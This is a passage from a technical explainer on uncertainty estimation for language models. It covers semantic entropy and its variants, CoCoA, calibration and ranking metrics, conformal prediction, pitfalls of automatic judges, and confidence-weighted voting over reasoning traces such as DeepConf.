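The entailment model needs the question as well as the answers, because the single word "Canberra" implies nothing by itself. Testing entailment in both directions separates vague answers from specific ones, since "Canberra" implies "a city in Australia" but not the reverse.

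Comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group reduces the number of comparisons. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but 12 comparisons are enough if the six Canberra answers come first, followed by the three Sydney answers and the one Melbourne answer. This shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. A real classifier's judgments sometimes violate this assumption, so the order of the answers can affect the groups.

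If the ten answers about Australia all have different wordings, the calculation from counts is as follows:

| Group | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The entropy over meanings is 0.90 nats. The entropy over wordings is 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers, and would still be 2.30 if all ten differently worded answers named Canberra. For the split of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the entropy over meanings is 1.23 nats, so semantic entropy differs between the two cases even though their agreement scores are equal.

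Published semantic entropy scores come from different formulas. In one of Kuhn and colleagues' examples, "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Grouping the two answers that mean the same thing lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33 nats. The paper's formula for sampled answers, which averages −ln p(c) over the groups with equal weight, would give 1.20. A later version rescales the group probabilities to add up to 1 and weights each group by its probability, which gives 0.33. The version based on counts, called discrete semantic entropy, needs no probabilities. A threshold chosen for one formula should not be reused with another.

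### How well it detects errors

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models with up to 30 billion parameters. With ten answers per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a given passage. Counting the groups had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the model gave an average of 3.89 different answers to questions it got wrong and 1.89 to questions it got right.

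The main evidence for semantic entropy comes from a larger study in *Nature*, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

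They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and arithmetic word problems. The models answered 400 test questions from each dataset in full sentences, without any supporting passages. For each question, a model wrote one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which GPT-4 marked against a reference answer, and ten more at a temperature of 1 for the entropy. These are the average AUROCs over the 30 combinations of model and dataset:

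| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with sampled answers and marked examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Probe on the final hidden state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the discrete version performed about as well. Semantic entropy's lead of 0.099 over the entropy of wordings is the most informative figure, because the two methods use the same samples and differ mainly in the grouping. The test counted every kind of error, including consistent ones that semantic entropy is not designed to detect, so the scores probably understate how well it detects confabulations.

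The grouping can also cause errors. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The entailment model put these answers in separate groups, so a correct answer received a high uncertainty score. Questions with several valid answers, such as the earlier one about desert animals, cause the same problem even when the grouping is right.

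### Reducing the cost

Sampling five to ten extra answers multiplies the compute per query by roughly five to ten. Sampling fewer makes the discrete entropy estimate crude. With two answers it can only be 0 or 0.69 nats, and with one it is always 0.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses Bayesian statistics to get better estimates from small samples. The method starts with a prior belief about how probability is spread over the possible meanings, updates it after each answer, and computes the expected entropy. Suppose there are two possible meanings and every split of probability between them is equally plausible at first. After two matching answers, the expected entropy is 0.46 nats, because two answers are weak evidence that the model would always agree with itself. After ten matching answers, it falls to 0.25 nats.

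Sequence probabilities narrow the estimate further. If the model gave a sampled answer a probability of 0.95, that answer's meaning must have a probability of at least 0.95. If there are only two possible meanings, the entropy cannot exceed 0.20 nats, so the method can work with a single answer. The number of possible meanings is usually unknown, so Ciosek and colleagues used 200 training questions per model and dataset to estimate how it varies.

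The method also adjusts the number of answers sampled for each question. It should keep sampling until the variance of the entropy estimate falls below a chosen threshold, but the inequality in the paper's pseudocode is reversed. On average, it needed 41 percent fewer samples than earlier estimators to reach the same AUROC.

The Bayesian estimate's advantage is largest for small samples. For Llama 3.2 on TriviaQA, it scored 0.768 with two answers per question, against 0.699 for the discrete estimate. With five answers, the scores were 0.792 and 0.775. For Mistral Small, the newest and largest model tested at 24 billion parameters, methods that need less computation sometimes did better than the Bayesian estimate with two answers. P(True) beat it on real search queries, 0.731 to 0.705, and sequence probability beat it on general-knowledge questions, 0.698 to 0.667. With five answers, the Bayesian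 estimate led on both.

Semantic entropy probes need extra samples only for training. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) had a model write one answer to each training question, saved a hidden state, and computed the discrete semantic entropy of ten further answers. They split the entropies into high and low at the cutoff that minimized the variance within the two groups, then trained a linear probe to predict a question's group from the hidden state. The trained probe reads one hidden state, which can come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

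Training requires questions but no correct answers, so the data is easy to collect. The probes also transferred to new tasks better than probes trained on correctness, which failed on unfamiliar data as described in the previous section. They were less accurate than the methods that sample ten answers. They are also trained to predict low entropy when the model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, so they can miss such errors.

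### Adding the model's own probability

Semantic entropy gives one score to the question, whichever answer the user receives. In the Australian example it is 0.90 nats whether the program returns Canberra or Sydney. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, instead score the answer y that the program returns. They multiply an uncertainty score for that answer by its average dissimilarity to M sampled answers:

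u(y) = −ln p(y) × (1/M) Σ_i (1 − s(y, y_i))

Here s is a similarity between 0 and 1. Suppose s is 1 for answers naming the same city and 0 otherwise, and the program returns Canberra with a sequence probability of 0.3. The average dissimilarity is 0.4, so the score is 1.20 × 0.4 = 0.48. If it returns Sydney with a probability of 0.1, the score is 2.30 × 0.7 = 1.61. The first factor can also be perplexity or mean token entropy.

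Vashurin and colleagues chose this design because models often assign very different probabilities to paraphrases of the same answer, which makes sums and averages of those probabilities unreliable. They tested it on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B with greedy decoding. They use the same scale as Stacey and colleagues' probe results, where 0 is a random ranking, 1 is a perfect one, and at most half of the answers are discarded.

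| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.356 | 0.343 | 0.033 |
| Sequence probability | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.328 |
| CoCoA with sequence probability | 0.451 | 0.519 | 0.378 |

Sequence probability beats semantic entropy on all three tasks here, while Ciosek and colleagues found the opposite in most of their tests with five samples. The kind of answer probably explains part of the difference. The question-answering column includes multiple-choice questions, where wording hardly varies, so grouping answers by meaning makes little difference. Farquhar and colleagues asked for full sentences, which a model can phrase in many ways.

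In an independent comparison, Hobelsberger and colleagues found smaller gains for CoCoA. They ran it with ten samples on Llama 3.2 3B, using 310 to 500 questions from each of four datasets, and compared it with sequence probability, which needs no extra samples. CoCoA's AUROC was 0.687 against 0.673 on yes-or-no questions and 0.844 against 0.836 on reading comprehension, and both methods scored 0.841 on trivia. On grade-school mathematics, CoCoA did worse, with 0.786 against 0.838. Vashurin and colleagues had warned about such cases, because a general similarity model can give two solutions a high similarity score even when they reach different numbers. Extracting the final numbers and comparing those is safer for mathematics.

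### Choosing samples, temperature and grouping

The score is more likely to detect a rare answer when more samples are drawn. If a model gives a rival answer 10 percent of the time, that answer has a 59 percent chance of not appearing in five samples and a 35 percent chance of not appearing in ten. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often sufficient, and Farquhar and colleagues chose ten. The maximum discrete entropy also rises with the number of samples, from 1.61 nats for five to 2.30 for ten, so changing the number requires a new threshold.

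The evidence on temperature is mixed. For OPT on TriviaQA, a temperature of 0.5 gave the best AUROC, because lower temperatures produced too little variety and higher ones too many poor answers. Hobelsberger and colleagues chose 0.7, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and did not find their method particularly sensitive to the sampling settings. The answer shown to the user should come from a separate run with greedy decoding or a low temperature. In Vashurin and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B solved 54.8 percent of grade-school mathematics problems with greedy decoding but only 23.4 percent with a single sample at a temperature of 1.

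To group answers, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, an entailment model with 1.5 billion parameters. They labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that the model judged equivalence with 92.7 percent accuracy on TriviaQA and 95.5 percent on CoQA. Farquhar and colleagues preferred GPT-3.5 for full sentences because it agreed well with human judges and helped detect errors. A developer should read a few dozen groups before trusting the scores. If paraphrases are in separate groups, the grouping is too strict and will make correct answers look uncertain. If different names or dates share a group, it is too loose and wrong answers will look certain.

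### Answers that contain many claims

Two sampled biographies of the same person may contain no conflicting facts but include different ones, in a different order. Comparing the full texts would wrongly count these differences as disagreement. Resampling one sentence at a time does not help, since the new sentence may be about the person's family when the original was about their job.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested individual claims. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other online coverage, and the researchers used a prompt to split the text into 150 claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 gave three new short answers to each question. The researchers then computed the discrete semantic entropy of each question's three answers together with the original claim, and averaged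 it over the six questions.

The researchers relaxed the grouping rule for this task, so two answers matched if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. GPT-4 often declined to answer, using phrases such as "not available". If more than half the answers contained such a phrase, the researchers set the uncertainty to its maximum, because matching refusals would otherwise count as agreement.

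The method had a higher AUROC than P(True) and than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But when the most doubtful 20 percent of claims were removed, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True). Most of the method's errors came from the generated questions, which sometimes missed the point of the claim. The method also takes a lot of computation because it samples 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for 21 short biographies.

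### When a model repeats the same mistake

If the model had answered "Sydney" ten times, the agreement score would be 1 and the semantic entropy 0. CoCoA would also be 0, because it multiplies the uncertainty from the sequence probability by a dissimilarity of zero. The false answer would therefore appear highly reliable on all three measures. Farquhar acknowledged this limit when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the *Nature* study: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

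For high-risk uses, Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest taking the larger of the two uncertainty scores instead of their product, which is more cautious. The scores would first need a common scale. This rule would flag a false answer that the model gives repeatedly but assigns low probability, but it would miss a repeated false answer that the model assigns high probability.

Long answers may be especially prone to the problem because one false claim can lead to others. If a model names the wrong employer for a scientist, it may go on to invent a job title and a laboratory there. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this snowballing in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Claude, with access to web search, extracted the claims from the models' long answers and checked them. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the 8-billion-parameter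 model's next claim was unsupported 29 percent of the time after a supported claim and 50 percent of the time after an unsupported one.

Chakrabarti then tested whether semantic entropy detects the later errors as strongly as the first ones. For each unsupported claim, an entailment model judged whether each of 25 other answers to the same prompt implied the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The score was the entropy over those three categories. These are the averages for the first unsupported claim in a run and for those that directly followed it:

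| Model | First claim | Following claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 |

The scores were 28 to 34 percent lower for the following claims, which outnumbered the first ones 10,900 to 2,858. Chakrabarti attributes the drop to the model's commitment to its first error. Token entropy rises at the first unsupported claim but loses half of that rise within one token, while disagreement with a larger reference model takes three to five tokens to fall by half.

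The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's claim that semantic entropy "goes blind". The comparison covers only unsupported claims, so it cannot show how often the score would rank them below supported ones. The model also wrote the other 25 answers by starting from the prompt again, so they did not have to mention the claim. If none of them mentioned the invented laboratory, all 25 would count as neutral and the entropy would be zero, even though the model never repeated the error. Farquhar and colleagues reduce this problem by asking a question about each claim. Chakrabarti did not compare detectors directly, and no human checked Claude's labels.

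Detecting consistent errors requires information from outside the model's own answers, such as a document, a web search or a different model. Kossen and colleagues note that retrieval can be combined with uncertainty scores, since it does not depend on them. Before adding retrieval, a developer can estimate how much it is needed by counting how many known wrong answers have zero semantic entropy. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times for 30 out of 100 such questions, any semantic entropy threshold that rejected those 30 would also reject every correct answer.

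## Testing whether an uncertainty score can be trusted

A stated confidence of 90 percent or a semantic entropy of 0.90 nats means little until someone compares such scores with answers known to be right or wrong. Researchers use several measures for this comparison, each suited to a different decision, and a score can do very well on one measure and very poorly on another.

### Four measures and their uses

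Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.6, and gets three right in each group.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence. It takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin b, then averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the n answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

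The gap is 0.3 for the first group and 0 for the second, so ECE is 0.15. ECE matters when a program uses the confidence as a probability. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses four, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds 80 percent. A program that relied on the 0.9 would predict an average gain of half a point per answer but lose a full point instead.

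The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, each right answer adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total over the ten answers is 2.85, so the Brier score is 0.285. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule because, if the true chance of being right is q, the expected penalty for stating p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest at p = q. It is useful for choosing between two methods when their probabilities will feed several decisions that weigh errors differently.

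AUROC is how often a right answer scores above a wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs. The score orders six pairs correctly and six incorrectly, and twelve are ties, so AUROC is 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it also works for scores that are not probabilities. A developer can use it to choose which score to rank answers by for human review.

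The risk-coverage curve helps set a threshold. Coverage is the fraction of questions the program answers when it withholds answers that score below the threshold, and risk is the error rate among the answers it gives. In the example, risk is 40 percent whether the program gives all ten answers or only the five at 0.9. The prediction rejection ratio, the 0-to-1 scale used for several results in earlier sections, summarises a similar curve. It divides the score's improvement over random rejection by the improvement that perfect rejection would bring.

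| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Risk at half coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five (three right), 0.6 for five (three right) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 0.6 for all ten (six right) | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 40% on average |
| 0.8 for five (four right), 0.4 for five (two right) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 | 20% |

The second score also assigns the same confidence to every answer, so it cannot rank them by how likely they are to be correct, even though it is calibrated. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use a constant score like this to argue that calibration alone is a poor test.

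ECE can also improve because the model gets better at the task. A model that is always 95 percent confident has an ECE of 0.35 if it gets 60 percent of answers right, and 0.05 if it gets 90 percent right. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models on tasks with exactly one right output, such as multiplying matrices, and found this effect. Reasoning improved accuracy by 78.2 percent and ECE by 60.8 percent relative to the same models without it, but lowered AUROC by 23.3 percent. The gain in accuracy statistically explained the gain in calibration.

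### Recalibrating a score

Recalibration turns a score into a probability that matches past results. It requires held-out data, meaning labelled answers that the developer does not use to build the score or run the final test.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each confidence, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a constant T, chosen to best fit the held-out outcomes. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.6 becomes 0.55. (This temperature does not affect how the model samples its answers.) Temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, so it can't correct a confidence of 0.9 on questions the model gets right 30 percent of the time.

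Platt scaling can, because it adds a second constant:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

Here s can be any score, such as a log-probability or a semantic entropy, and a and b are fitted on the held-out data. This is the linear probe's formula with a single input. Fitting it to the ten answers above gives a = 0, because both groups are equally accurate, so it assigns 0.6 to every answer. ECE falls to zero, but AUROC stays at 0.5 because recalibration cannot supply a ranking that the original score lacks.

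When a is positive for a confidence score, Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. Binned calibration replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, so different confidences in the same bin become tied. Amit and colleagues found that binned calibration gave the lowest ECE of the methods they compared but made the ranking worse. A system can use the raw score to rank answers and the recalibrated score wherever it needs a probability.

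### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. The usual version has four steps:

1. Choose a score that is high when a candidate answer looks implausible, such as 1 minus its share of the sampled answers.
2. Compute this score for the right answer to each of n held-out questions.
3. Sort the n scores from low to high and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable miss rate. With 99 questions and α = 0.1, this is the 90th.
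4. For a new question, return every candidate whose score is no higher than that threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7. In the earlier example, Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne had shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so their scores are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The program returns Canberra and Sydney. A larger set indicates more uncertainty.

The guarantee assumes that the new question is like the held-out ones. The score of its right answer is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the 99 sorted scores, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being no higher than the 90th.

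This argument assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping the new question with a held-out one would not change the probabilities. Random draws from the same stream of questions satisfy this assumption, but questions from next year's users or a different department may not. The 90 percent is also an average over questions, so the rate could be 99 percent on easy topics and 70 percent on hard ones. It is an average over possible held-out sets too, and with 99 held-out questions, the true rate for the threshold from one set typically differs from 90 percent by about three percentage points.

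For generated text, the right answer must also be among the candidates. If the model never samples it for 20 percent of questions, sets of samples cannot contain the right answer 90 percent of the time. In conformal prediction, "coverage" means how often the set contains the right answer, while on a risk-coverage curve it means the share of questions the program answers. A later section discusses conformal thresholds for stopping a reasoning trace.

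### Which scores do best

Several recent studies have compared uncertainty scores side by side. The broadest is *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering tasks from trivia to code and tool use.

| Study | Models | Questions | Scores compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobelsberger and colleagues, October 2025 | Llama 3.2 3B | Four datasets, 310 to 994 questions each | 4 methods, some in several versions |
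| *Why Don't You Know?*, April 2026 | Five, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 | 539 matched triplets | 16 |
| Li and colleagues, June 2026 | Four main models, 3 to 14 billion parameters | 17 datasets | 16 |
| Matta and colleagues, July 2026 | Mainly a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model | 1,500 short factual questions, plus tests of consistency | 3 |

On small open models, a single stated confidence usually does worse than the alternatives. On grade-school mathematics, Hobelsberger and colleagues found an average stated confidence of 98.8 percent but an accuracy of 65.1 percent. The ECE was 0.335 for stated confidence, 0.104 for sequence probability, and 0.081 for CoCoA, which combines sequence probability with agreement among samples. Stated confidence also ranked the answers barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.548. Li and colleagues tested the same 3B model and measured an average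 AUROC across all tasks of 0.580 for stated confidence and 0.679 to 0.693 for three ways of comparing samples. Matta and colleagues found a larger gap on their reasoning model, with an AUROC of 0.559 for stated confidence and 0.825 for agreement among 16 answers.

In the April study, however, GPT-4.1's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.921 on questions with one right answer, while the next best method reached only 0.794. The AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.625 on questions with several valid answers. A smaller test with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 compared five methods that need only text. Stated confidence trailed three of the sampling methods on single-answer questions but came first on a mixture of clear, multi-answer and vague questions. Results from small models are therefore a poor reason to dismiss stated confidence in a large one.

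The studies also disagree about P(True). Matta and colleagues found that it did far worse than agreement among samples, scoring 0.596 against 0.825. Li and colleagues found the reverse for Qwen3-8B on question answering, where a score similar to P(True) reached 0.769 and the best text-only sampling method reached 0.626. In Matta's study, most P(True) values lay close to 0 or 1, which left little room for ranking. Li's average also includes multiple-choice questions, where comparing samples probably helps less.

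Access to hidden states does not guarantee a better uncertainty score. In Li and colleagues' tests on the 3B model, methods averaged 0.661 with text only, 0.665 with token probabilities and 0.659 with hidden states. The best of the trained probes did much better than the hidden-state average, reaching 0.820 on question answering for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.760 for perplexity. However, Li and colleagues trained and tested the probes on parts of the same datasets, which is the easy case in Stacey and colleagues' transfer experiments. The task mattered as much as the method. On summarisation, no method exceeded 0.70 for any of the four models, while one probe reached 0.93 on tool calls.

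The best method can also depend on the kind of question. In *Why Don't You Know?*, semantic density had the best rejection ratio on single-answer questions, at 0.644. This method measures how much of the samples' probability lies close in meaning to the answer given. Semantic entropy was best on questions with several valid answers and within 0.01 of the best method on both mixtures that included vague questions. That makes semantic entropy a reasonable default when a developer does not know what users will ask, though no method had a rejection ratio above 0.46 on the questions with several valid answers or on either mixture.

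Some of the published figures need caution. Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled sequence probability and CoCoA scores to run from 0 to 1, using the range of values in the test data. The rescaled scores are not probabilities, so their ECE partly reflects the rescaling. Other figures are inconsistent, because ECE can never be smaller than the gap between overall accuracy and average confidence. For stated confidence aggregated over five separate answers to each mathematics problem, the paper lists 78.1 percent accuracy and 47.0 percent average confidence, a gap of 0.311, but an ECE of only 0.145. These figures cannot all describe the same answers and confidence scores. The figures for sample consistency on reading comprehension have the same problem.

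Li and colleagues report over 500 AUROC values in their main results. Dozens are close to 0.50 but none is below it, although some should have fallen below it by chance. They may have reversed scores that ranked answers backwards, which a user without labels could not do.

Matta and colleagues also tested whether confidences obey the laws of probability. The confidences of all the distinct answers to a question should add up to 1, but when the model stated its confidence, the total was off by 5.055 on average, as if the model were nearly certain of six different answers. They then compared confidence on two-step questions with confidence on the second step alone, when the model was given the answer to the first. Confidence measured by agreement among samples was lower on the second step alone in 31 percent of cases, which they count as incoherent because that question is easier.

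That conclusion is too strong. A model might name the wrong director for a film but reliably name that person's spouse. Giving it the real director's name could reasonably raise its uncertainty about who that director's spouse is. Chance will also produce some reversals with only 16 samples.

### How a test can mislead

Most tests rely on an automatic judge to mark answers, either a rule that counts shared words or a second language model. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 61 used an automatic judge. Only 14 of those checked it against human judgments.

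Random mistakes by the judge pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but leave the order of the methods intact. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for a judge that errs with probability p:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If the judge mislabels 10 percent of answers (p = 0.1), a true AUROC of 0.85 is measured as 0.78. The formula is exact only if right and wrong answers are equally common. If the model gets 90 percent of answers right, the same error rate means that half of the answers the judge marks wrong are actually right, and the measured AUROC falls to 0.67. Tests of strong models therefore need especially accurate labels.

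In practice, automatic judges make systematic errors. Ilia and Aziz had people grade 100 answers in each of twelve combinations of model and question set, then compared seven uncertainty scores under human and automatic labels. With human labels, stated confidence was the best score for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.92. Labels from judges that agreed well with people lowered its AUROC by 0.11 on average, and labels from the worst judges dropped it from first place to an average rank of 4.4. Weak scores usually lost less, and some appeared to improve. A judge's overall agreement with people only roughly predicted how much it would distort the comparison. Even with human labels, five of the seven scores came first in at least one combination, so judge errors cannot explain all the disagreement among studies.

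A researcher can also make a method look better, deliberately or not, by choosing a judge that favours it. Perplexity ranked among the top three methods in 12.5 percent of Ielanskyi and colleagues' tests when they averaged over several language-model judges, but in 44.4 percent when they chose the most favourable judge for each test. They recommend computing AUROC separately with each judge and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the random variation in the estimate.

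The choice of judge can affect calibration more than ranking. When *The Alignment Tax* (2026) replaced a word-overlap judge with a language model on 790 questions, the AUROC of one uncertainty score rose from 0.571 to 0.599, while measured accuracy rose from 25.9 to 54.6 percent. An average confidence of 55 percent would look badly overconfident under the first judge and about right under the second.

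Answer length is a particularly damaging source of error because it can affect both the uncertainty score and the judge that marks answers right or wrong. Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra". F1, a common measure of word overlap, gives this sentence 0.29 out of 1 because five of its six words are not in the reference. A judge with a cutoff of 0.5 marks it wrong. Sequence probability also falls with length, so a score based on it appears to have detected an error. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight uncertainty methods with seven judges. Token and character counts, used as uncertainty scores, did well under the overlap judges but came last under language-model judges, which agreed best with people on 450 hand-marked answers. The early semantic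 entropy results of Kuhn and colleagues relied on word overlap.

Wide bins can hide calibration errors, and bins with few answers can show errors that are only chance. Suppose a model gives five answers with confidence 0.9, three of them right, and five with confidence 0.6, four of them right. In separate bins, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0.2, so ECE is 0.25. In one wide bin, the average confidence is 0.75 and the accuracy is 0.7, so overconfidence and underconfidence mostly cancel and ECE drops to 0.05. With few answers in a bin, accuracy is noisy. If ten answers each have a 50 percent chance of being right, their accuracy will differ from 50 percent by an average of 12 points by chance. With 100 answers, the average difference is 4 points. Hobelsberger and colleagues used ten bins, while Matta and colleagues used twenty and squared the gaps, so their calibration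 errors are not comparable.

Questions with several valid answers can hurt a score more than the averages given earlier show. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rejection ratio of each of the 16 methods in *Why Don't You Know?* fell by 0.39 to 0.69 on these questions. Incomplete answer lists make this worse because the judge then marks valid answers as wrong.

Pooling different kinds of questions can make an uncertainty score look more useful than it is. The score may get a high AUROC by separating easy tasks from hard ones, yet fail to find the mistakes within a single output. When Amit and colleagues compared individual elements of the same output, such as the numbers in one matrix, AUROC was only 0.45 to 0.70 for many models.

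Calibration also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of easy questions correctly and 50 percent of hard ones. A constant confidence of 70 percent is perfectly calibrated on a test with equal numbers of each, but 20 points too high if users ask only hard questions. The best method on one set of questions may also not be the best on another. Amit and colleagues ranked confidence scores by AUROC on their own tasks and on competition mathematics, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.68. Agreement with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, was weak.

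### A procedure for validating a score

1. Write down the decision the score will serve and the cost of a wrong answer. Use AUROC to choose a ranking, the risk-coverage curve to set a threshold, and ECE with the Brier score if the program needs a probability.
2. Draw a few hundred questions at random from real use, including vague ones and ones with several valid answers. Let the deployed model answer them with its normal settings.
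3. Have people mark at least 100 answers. If a judge will mark the rest, compute each method's AUROC on those 100 with both sets of labels, and replace the judge if the order of the methods changes. Ilia and Aziz found that samples of this size could tell good judges from bad ones, and they warn against borrowing a judge that someone else validated on a different task.
4. Split the questions in two. Fit any recalibration and choose the threshold on the first half, then measure everything on the second.
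5. Compare the score with answer length and with a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy. A useful ranking should beat length on AUROC, and a useful probability should beat the constant on the Brier score.
6. Plot accuracy against confidence, with the number of answers in each bin, and repeat the plot for each important topic. Report a margin of error. If the program accepts 150 answers and 6 are wrong, the observed risk is 4 percent, but the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8 percent.
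7. Repeat the test on fresh questions whenever the model, the prompt or the users change.

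## Choosing among parallel reasoning traces

Reasoning traces for the same problem often end in different answers, so a program needs a rule for picking one. The usual rule is self-consistency, or majority voting, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. The program samples many traces at a temperature above zero and returns the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5 percent with one trace and 74.4 percent with a majority vote over 40 traces, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

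The right answer can win with fewer than half the votes. If 30 percent of traces reach it and the other 70 percent are spread evenly over seven wrong answers, a large vote will almost always return the right answer. If one wrong answer instead gets 40 percent of the traces, adding more traces makes the vote more likely to return that wrong answer.

When a model reasons, its wrong answers to a problem are more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match, using Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning on or off from the same weights. For example, if four wrong traces give 12, 12, 12 and 15, three of the six pairs match, a rate of 0.5. The rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition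 problems, it was 0.509 with reasoning and 0.379 without. However, reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the traces were right, from 36.9 to 13.6 percent on average, so there were fewer problems on which a majority vote could pick a wrong answer.

Voting over many traces takes a lot of compute. In tests by Fu and colleagues, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B generated 323 million tokens to answer the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American high-school math competition, with a vote over 512 traces for each problem. Confidence scores could make a vote more accurate or reduce the number of traces it needs.

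### Weighting and filtering the votes

In a weighted vote, each trace adds its confidence score to the total for its answer. Suppose three traces answer 7, with confidences of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and two answer 12, with confidences of 2.0 and 1.9. The answer 7 would win a majority vote by three to two, but 12 wins the weighted vote by 3.9 to 3.0.

An answer's total is its number of votes times their average confidence. Two votes can therefore beat three only if their average confidence is more than 1.5 times as high. Trace scores built from token confidence probably differ by much less than that. The default cutoff in Fu and colleagues' code is 17, so realistic scores might be 16 for each of the three traces that answer 7 and 18 for each of the other two. The answer 7 then wins by 48 to 36, although the other two traces still score higher individually.

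Filtering avoids this problem by discarding low-scoring traces before the vote. Keeping the two highest-scoring traces of the five leaves only the answer 12. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) instead weights each vote in proportion to exp(c/T), where c is the trace's confidence and T is a constant unrelated to the sampling temperature. With T = 2, a trace scoring 18 counts 2.72 times as much as one scoring 16, and 12 wins by 5.4 to 3. With T = 10, it counts only 1.22 times as much, and 7 wins by 3 to 2.4. A very large T gives a plain majority vote, and a very small one selects the most confident trace's answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned T on held-out questions for each model and confidence score.

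### DeepConf

DeepConf, which Fu and colleagues published in August 2025, combines weighting with filtering. It starts from the token confidence defined earlier and offers three scores that each focus on part of a trace:

- Lowest window: the lowest average over any 2,048 consecutive tokens, which is the score Mallappa tested.
- Lowest tenth of windows: the mean of the lowest 10 percent of these window averages.
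- Final part: the average over the last 2,048 tokens.

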